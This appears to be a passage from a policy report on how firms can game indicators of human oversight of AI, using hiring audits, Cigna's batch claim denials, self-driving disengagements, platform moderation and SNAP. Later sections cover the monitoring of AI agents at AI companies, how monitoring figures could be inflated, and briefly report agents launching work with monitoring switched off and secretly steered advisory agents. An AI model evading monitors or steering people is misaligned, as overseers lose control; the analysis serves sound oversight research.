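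Weak enforcement made it easier for companies not to publish audits. According to DLA Piper, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Of their test calls to the city's complaints line, 75 per cent never reached the agency. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, had already concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. By November 2024, Metaxa and co-authors (2025) had found only 116 public audits.

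The law's problems so far owe more to a loose definition and neglect by the regulator than to any proven scheme to evade it. Stricter enforcement may help to distinguish these explanations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. If employers begin to publish audits for tools they have used all along, that will show that they had such tools when they published no audits.

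Audits can also hide differences between jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between ratios for individual positions and ratios for all positions combined. A company-wide review rate could similarly hide differences between types of decisions. If people examine all 9,000 of a company's routine AI decisions and none of its 1,000 consequential ones, its review rate is 90 per cent.

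### Health insurers' denials

Many American states require a doctor to be involved before an insurer refuses to pay for care as medically unnecessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna signed off some of these refusals in batches. Cigna's software, PxDx, first compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

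At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A regulator who looked only at the review rate would have seen 100 per cent, with no denials made without a person. Of these figures, only the time per review revealed a problem.

Cigna said that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive services that patients had already received. Doctors may add little when a mismatch is obvious, but 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open a patient's file, so the doctors' signatures can't have reflected individual medical judgement. This is the clearest cosmetic response of the four cases, because a step intended as a safeguard had become a formality. It is harder to establish whether Cigna designed the process to get around the legal requirement or mainly to save money. Appeals would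 not have exposed many errors, since Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to challenge these denials.

Employers can also discourage overrides directly. The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm guided staff and did not determine coverage. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting what an AI system produces.

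The Cigna report led to lawsuits and questions from Congress. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and has barred insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. The law sets no minimum time for the decision.

### Human takeovers in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver on California's public roads have had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year. A disengagement occurs when the automated system fails and hands over control, or when safety requires the driver to take over. The number of disengagements per mile driven is similar to an override rate, which is the number of overrides per output examined.

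A high figure did not automatically lead to a penalty, but journalists used the reports to rank companies. For 2018, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 11,000 miles and Apple about one every 1.1 miles. This ten-thousand-fold gap surely overstates how much worse Apple's cars were, partly because Apple counted nearly every takeover for part of the year, then switched to counting only those it considered important. Companies also tested on different roads, and drivers have fewer reasons to intervene on an easy motorway than in a crowded city centre.

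Telling drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble prevents crashes but increases the number of disengagements a company reports, so a reckless company can report fewer by telling its drivers to wait. Readers can't tell from the published totals whether a high count reflects caution or poor software, or whether any company deliberately held its drivers back. The totals show that a vague definition can make companies' figures incomparable even without a penalty.

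In 2025 the department proposed replacing these reports with broader data, including sudden braking, vehicles getting stuck in traffic, and system failures that affect driving. Most of these events are easier to define than a necessary driver intervention, and several concern what the car did on the road rather than how its driver reacted.

### Automated moderation on online platforms

When an online platform removes a post in the EU, the Digital Services Act requires it to tell the user why, and whether it used automation to find the post or to decide what to do. Platforms send these explanations to a public database, where they must label each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

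Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the statements with the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X, formerly Twitter. X declared in the database that it had used no automation, although its transparency report described automated moderation tools.

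Some of the confusion comes from vague categories. Suppose a moderator decides that a video is illegal, and software then removes 100,000 copies of it. A platform could count 100,000 human decisions, because a person judged the content, or one human decision and 100,000 automated ones. "Partially automated" is even vaguer, since it could cover both a case that a moderator studies with the help of software and a hundred removals that a moderator approves with one click.

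The Act doesn't impose a penalty when the declared share of automated decisions reaches a certain level, so X had no threshold to avoid. Careless reporting or a different reading of the categories explains its entries at least as well as gaming does. Platforms have a stronger incentive for gaming when a user complains about a removal, because the Act forbids them from deciding complaints solely by automated means. A platform that lets software settle complaints has good reason to attribute the decisions to a person, and regulators can't tell from a database entry whether that person read the complaint.

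## How firms could manage oversight indicators if thresholds had consequences

No regulator is known to act automatically on an indicator of human oversight, so how firms would respond can only be inferred from cases in other fields. Those cases are a better guide to the kinds of response than to their size, because nobody has measured what it costs a company to make its oversight of AI look better than it is.

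| Indicator | Cheapest cosmetic response | Real response | Earlier evidence for the cosmetic one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Review easy cases | Review the cases most likely to be wrong | Nursing homes met minimum hours with cheaper staff |
| Override rate | Change something trivial | Correct more real errors | English hospitals made placeholder admissions to meet a time limit |
| Time per review | Leave the file open on the screen | Read the file | French firms misstated a headcount that nobody checked |
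| Reviewers per volume of decisions | Bring in staff for the reporting week | Employ enough staff all year | Nursing homes added staff hours around inspections |
| Share of decisions made without a person | Call the AI's decision a recommendation | Have a person decide | Cigna's doctors signed refusals in about a second each |

### Reviewing the easy cases

Suppose an insurer's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day. Of these, 2,000 are hard and contain 240 errors, and 8,000 are easy and contain 60. A new rule requires people to review at least 20 per cent of the decisions, or 2,000 a day, but doesn't specify which ones. Reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors in the decisions they review and never reject a correct one. A hard decision takes five minutes to review and an easy one takes one minute, and each reviewer has 400 minutes a day.

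| | Hard cases only | Random cases | Easy cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors in the reviewed cases | 240 | 60 | 15 |
| Errors caught | 168 | 42 | about 10 |
| Errors that get through | 132 | 258 | about 290 |
| Override rate | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers needed | 25 | 9 | 5 |

A regulator who sees only the review rate can't tell these three policies apart. Reviewing the easy cases lets through more than twice as many errors as reviewing the hard ones, but saves the insurer 20 salaries. Nobody has to plan this, because a manager who is behind on the quota will tell staff to clear the quick files first.

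A company that wanted to catch errors would do the opposite. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) presents a mathematical theory of delegating work to AI, which its developers have tested only on synthetic data. It recommends spending scarce review time where the estimated gain is largest. In the example, a minute spent reviewing hard cases catches about three times as many errors as a minute on easy ones.

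The regulator might notice the low override rate and add a second rule requiring reviewers to change at least 2 per cent of the decisions they examine, or 40 in 2,000. The insurer that reviews easy cases already has about 10 overrides, so it needs about 30 more. Its staff could reword 30 letters or round 30 payments to the nearest dollar, which might take half an hour a day. Its override rate would then nearly match that of a company honestly checking random cases. If staff reversed 30 correct decisions instead, the rule would harm 30 customers a day.

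Raising the quota could also reduce the number of errors found at a company acting in good faith. Suppose the insurer employs 25 reviewers, who spend five minutes on each hard case, and the regulator triples the minimum to 60 per cent. The same staff would then have an average of 100 seconds per case. They would see 270 of the 300 errors instead of 240, but if working faster lowered their catch rate from 70 per cent to below 62 per cent, they would find fewer errors than before.

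Overloaded reviewers may also start approving by reflex, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding companies accountable for applications built on language models, reports warnings that review can also become a formality when the AI writes fluently enough.

### Idle screens and borrowed staff

A minimum average review time would be easy to meet on paper. If the insurer's staff spend 12 seconds on each of 2,000 cases and the rule requires an average of 60, leaving four files open for 400 minutes each would make up nearly all the difference, with the other 1,996 reviews unchanged. Reporting the median instead of the mean would prevent this, because the median would still be 12 seconds. To raise the median, staff would have to leave more than half the files open for longer, which they could do by opening several at once.

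If the regulator counted reviewers during one reporting week each quarter, the insurer could employ five reviewers for most of the quarter and 25 in that week. Nursing homes increased nurses' hours only modestly around inspections, but qualified nurses are scarce, whereas an insurer could move people from its call centre to the review team for a week. If the regulator did not check skills, they would all count as reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would not count a reviewer who lacks the competence, information or time to do the job, which would prevent some of this.

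### Turning decisions into recommendations

The insurer could also reduce the number of decisions the rule covers. Suppose it reclassifies half of its AI decisions as recommendations that an employee adopts with one click. The rule now applies to 5,000 decisions a day, so the insurer needs only 1,000 reviews. If the reclassified half includes all 2,000 hard cases, only easy ones remain. Even an honest random sample of the remaining decisions could then miss all the errors in the hard cases.

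In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) expects companies to split up, rebrand or relocate AI functions to stay outside regulatory categories. The argument is conceptual and uses no data, but the history of British public spending categories makes the prediction plausible.

A new label changes little if people adopt whatever the system recommends. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI advice to organisations, explains why using an older economic theory that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An employee who sees only the AI system's summary of a claim has formal authority but little real authority.

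*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which experimenters secretly assigned each AI agent an option to favour. The people the agents advised chose that option 86 per cent of the time. How much the agents influenced these choices depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

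Courts can disregard what a firm calls a decision, as the EU's Court of Justice did with SCHUFA's credit scores, and regulators could do the same if they had records of each step. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) treat prediction, recommendation, decision and execution as separate stages and want an auditable record that links them. With such a record, a regulator could count how often the final outcome matched the AI system's first answer, whatever the insurer calls a decision. However, a high match rate would be as ambiguous as a low override rate.

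### Measures proposed for AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies that let AI agents do their AI research. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. That is 0.05 per cent of flagged records, but at most 0.0001 per cent of all records, which Pistillo and colleagues put at 50 million to 100 million a week. A company under a minimum review rate could therefore multiply its reported rate by at least 500 by calculating it from flagged records instead of all records. It could also have a person read an AI-written summary and count every record that contributed to it as reviewed.

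They propose replacing such figures with measures that better reflect whether oversight works. One is the time from an agent's action until a person has dealt with the problem. In a case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Under a one-hour limit, the company would pass if the measured time ended when the person opened the alert, but fail if it ended when the company stopped the run.

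A company could also shorten the average by making its monitors less sensitive, so that they raise fewer flags. At 50 reviews a week, a burst of 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, while 50 flags would take one. Hiring more reviewers or shutting down suspicious runs sooner would be a real improvement. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately any flags that AI agents resolve without a person, which would stop a company from improving its figures by letting AI clear the queue.

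Another proposed measure is the share of research tasks that AI leads from start to finish, with people supervising. Anthropic put its share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an overall share can hide lines of research that AI leads entirely. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks divided equally among ten lines of research, it might lead two or three tasks in each line, or every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies flag any line in which AI leads every task. A company could avoid the flag by having a person lead one minor task in each line.

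They also want companies to list the decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run. If the list had legal consequences, a company could keep it short, or split one large run into several that are each too small to need approval.

These proposals only partly address gaming. Pistillo and colleagues want outside experts or government assessors to check the figures, and doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough. They report that in the most extensive outside assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They also note that "review" may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. They propose that third parties corroborate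 the figures or collect the data themselves.

### Delayed warnings

Some researchers want oversight indicators for a different purpose, to notice a slow loss of human control before it becomes hard to reverse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI gradually replaces them, even if no AI system seizes power. It proposes tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. It also calls for early-warning indicators and research into tipping points beyond which people could not easily regain influence.

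*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect such a decline in military settings before the worst effects occur. But these forecasts depend on accurate data, and a threshold with consequences could lead firms to distort the data when accuracy matters most.

Suppose a regulator tracks an index of how much a company relies on AI without human checks, and steps in when the index goes above 100. The company's natural reading starts at 95 and rises by one point a month. As in the notch model, the company finds managing its reading worthwhile if its natural reading is no more than 4 points above the threshold.

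| Month | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reading | 99 | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 |
| Reported reading | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 105 |

Without management, the regulator would step in at month 6. With it, the reported index climbs to 100 and levels off, as if the company had brought its use of AI under control, then jumps five points in month 10. The delay is

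delay = management range ÷ monthly rise

or four months in this case. If the natural reading stopped rising at 103, the company would stay at 100 on paper and the regulator would never step in.

Understating an indicator delays regulatory action for less time when the underlying change is fast. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI leads rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. At that pace, a company that could hide four points would delay action by only about a month. But a month's delay would also matter more, because reliance on AI would be growing quickly.

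Managing the indicator would also hide rising variance, which some warning methods look for on the theory that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks and so fluctuates more. Suppose the company's natural weekly readings alternate between 96.5 and 97.5 in month 2, and between 101 and 103 in month 7. Their variance quadruples, from 0.25 to 1. But the variance of the reported readings falls from 0.25 to zero, because the company reports exactly 100 every week in month 7, so the method would indicate growing stability.

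A regulator who expected this could treat the flat line itself as a warning, since real activity rarely stays at exactly the same level for months. The company could respond by varying its reports between 98 and 100, but this would cost more because it would have to lower its readings further.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss evasion of limits on AI, but not of the metrics they propose. They argue that companies have a stronger incentive to get around a limit when it makes them give up more value, and that companies may hand authority to AI whatever the law intends. The same reasoning applies to an indicator once it triggers a limit.

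### Why thresholds might still improve oversight

Thresholds with consequences can also produce real responses, as England's four-hour target did. A minimum review rate could likewise help at a company that had not been checking anything. In the insurance example, reviewing random cases catches 42 errors a day, and even reviewing only the easy ones catches about 10. The rule would do net harm only if it encouraged something worse, such as a regulator or customers trusting the system too much.

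The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes in the United States buy food, is a current example. The federal government pays for the benefits, while the states decide who qualifies. Under a new law, states whose payment error rate is above 6 per cent in the 2026 fiscal year must start sharing the cost in 2028. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) estimates from existing error rates that 43 states will face penalties, and that for two-thirds of states these will exceed $100 million a year.

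Some states have begun looking for the causes of their errors. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* describes six months of free technical help to Arizona, North Carolina and Maryland. The organisation conducted more than 60 interviews, observed caseworkers and published a guide to reducing errors. This work is evidence of a real effort to reduce errors, but it does not yet show that errors have fallen.

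Companies are more likely to respond in this way when faking a measure takes nearly as much effort as improving it. Leaving a file open for five minutes takes little effort. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would require roughly that reviewers write a convincing assessment of 2,000 claims before seeing the AI system's answers. That used to take much more effort, but a company can now have a second AI system write those assessments in minutes. Any measure that relies on the effort of producing text has probably become easier to fake.

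Legal liability may deter some firms. If a company expects to save $1 million a year by faking reviews and sees a 10 per cent chance each year of getting caught, it will lose money on average only if the penalty exceeds $10 million. In 2017 Wisconsin agreed to pay almost $7 million to settle allegations that it had manipulated its SNAP error rate. The state admitted to improper practices that began in 2008 and earned it performance bonuses for three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*. Virginia had agreed to pay more than $7 million a few days earlier. These cases show that the authorities can catch manipulation, although the Wisconsin settlement came about nine years after the practices began. They don't show that the risk of getting caught deters it.

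Employees in several states had raised concerns that outside consultants were weakening the checks, and investigators followed these up. Staff disclosure might work even better for AI oversight, since reviewers know when their manager has told them to click through. Each reviewer is a potential witness, so companies will have fewer witnesses as they hand more of the reviewing to AI.

### Hidden cases with known errors

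A regulator could turn planted errors into an official test and count how many the company catches. American airport security projects images of fictional weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must test samples without being told the results, which the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to similarly plant flaws, such as a hidden way into a computer program, across all of their AI agents' work, including work that doesn't reach reviewers.

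In the insurance example, suppose the regulator plants 100 errors in the same proportions as the real ones, 80 in hard cases and 20 in easy ones. A company that reviews the hard cases will catch 56, while one that reviews a quarter of the easy cases will catch three or four. If the regulator instead planted errors only in the files that reviewers open, both companies would catch 70 per cent of them.

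Companies could manage this measure by learning to recognise the planted errors. Someone inside the company will probably know where they are, because they have to be removed before they affect a real customer. A company that designs its own test can also make the errors obvious. Reviewers may also concentrate harder when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, so the results probably overstate everyday performance.

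*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests checking whether planted errors are realistic by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the AI system's own errors by their miss rate on planted ones. If reviewers miss 60 per cent of the system's errors and 30 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the test overstates how well reviewers catch the system's errors. The check requires some other way of finding the system's own errors.

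Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 57 to 83 per cent. A regulator could not fairly use that result to enforce a minimum of 65 per cent. If reviewers caught the same share of 500 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 66 and 74 per cent.

Airport security also shows how hard it is to run such a programme well. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the results of covert tests of screeners were of questionable value, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. GAO says the airport security agency itself found deficiencies in 2015 in how it ran covert tests.

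### Independent re-review

Regulators could also have outsiders re-examine a random sample of decisions, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. SNAP has a system like this. According to FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger organisation, each state reviews a random sample of households, then the federal government re-reviews part of that sample and combines both sets of results to calculate the error rate.

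Wisconsin shows how an organisation can manage such a system. According to the Department of Justice, the state looked for reasons to drop cases with errors, partly by discouraging the people concerned from cooperating. It asked leading questions, gave error cases extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the error findings, and contested every disagreement with the federal reviewers. It also left information out of the documents it gave them.

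An AI company could do much the same. Suppose it samples 1,000 decisions and finds 70 errors, a rate of 7 per cent, when the limit is 6. If it drops 15 of the errors, claiming that their files are incomplete, it has 55 errors in 985 cases, or 5.6 per cent. The outside reviewers might agree with every remaining judgement and still get the wrong error rate. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the sample itself from the AI system's records and counting any missing file as an error.

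The USDA Office of Inspector General's audit *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) concluded that the states' reviews broke SNAP's rules, that federal oversight of them was inadequate and that the process understated the error rate. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge, had suspended its annual reporting of error rates after identifying concerns in 2014. An independent second review therefore needs an active reviewer, and a regulator that loses confidence in the data may have to go without the indicator for a time.

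### System logs

Software can record when a reviewer opened a case, which documents they looked at and what they changed. These logs are harder to falsify than a manager's estimate, as payroll records were in nursing homes. *Minimal Oversight* recommends keeping both the AI system's raw output and the corrected version, which would let a regulator see whether an override mattered or whether, for example, a reviewer had only changed a comma in each of thirty letters.

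A company could have the AI system insert a few serious-looking errors for reviewers to correct. It could also run a script that opens documents and scrolls through them. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes tamper-resistant audit trails and an independently controlled monitor, but has not built the system. A log that nobody can alter will still include staged activity.

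Logs also cover only the systems that a company connects to them. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's report of nearly complete monitoring applies to its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI reports monitoring in most but not all settings. If logged activity counted towards a threshold, a company would have a reason to move inconvenient work to systems that aren't logged. Gaps can also arise without the company causing them, as when OpenAI's own agents launched work with the monitoring switched off.

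### Averaging

Reporting average staffing over a quarter makes it less worthwhile to borrow staff for a reporting week. An insurer with five reviewers for 12 weeks and 25 in the 13th would report an average of about 6.5. To report an average of 25, it would have to employ 25 reviewers all quarter, or more than 25 for part of it.

A company could still choose when its reviewers work. If most hard cases arrive at night and most reviewers work during the day, average staffing will look adequate even though few reviewers are available for the hard cases. Quarterly averages hid understaffed Sundays at nursing homes in much the same way. A minimum staffing level for every shift would help. Averaging also doesn't stop a company from improving its figures with trivial overrides or easy cases, which it can easily do all year.

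### Checking outcomes

A regulator could measure the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent, such as the number of customers who receive a wrong decision, instead of measuring oversight itself. An insurer that reviewed only easy cases would do badly on this measure, whatever its review rate. In the simulation by He, a check of this kind accounted for nearly all the benefit of the anti-gaming design.

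The check depends on who finds the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, which found that 74 per cent rely mainly on people to evaluate their work. If those people are also the reviewers being assessed, any error they miss will also be missing from the outcome data. Complaints and appeals are more independent, but a company can discourage them with long forms and slow replies.

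Regulators may also count only one kind of error. Digital Government Hub points out that states currently face no penalty for refusing or ending food aid to eligible households. A state could therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by turning away people with complicated cases. A company judged only on wrong approvals would have the same incentive.

Regulators could reduce both problems by following up a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones, and counting wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. A company might then lower its error rate by avoiding customers whose cases are hardest to judge. To notice this, regulators would also need to know who had stopped applying.
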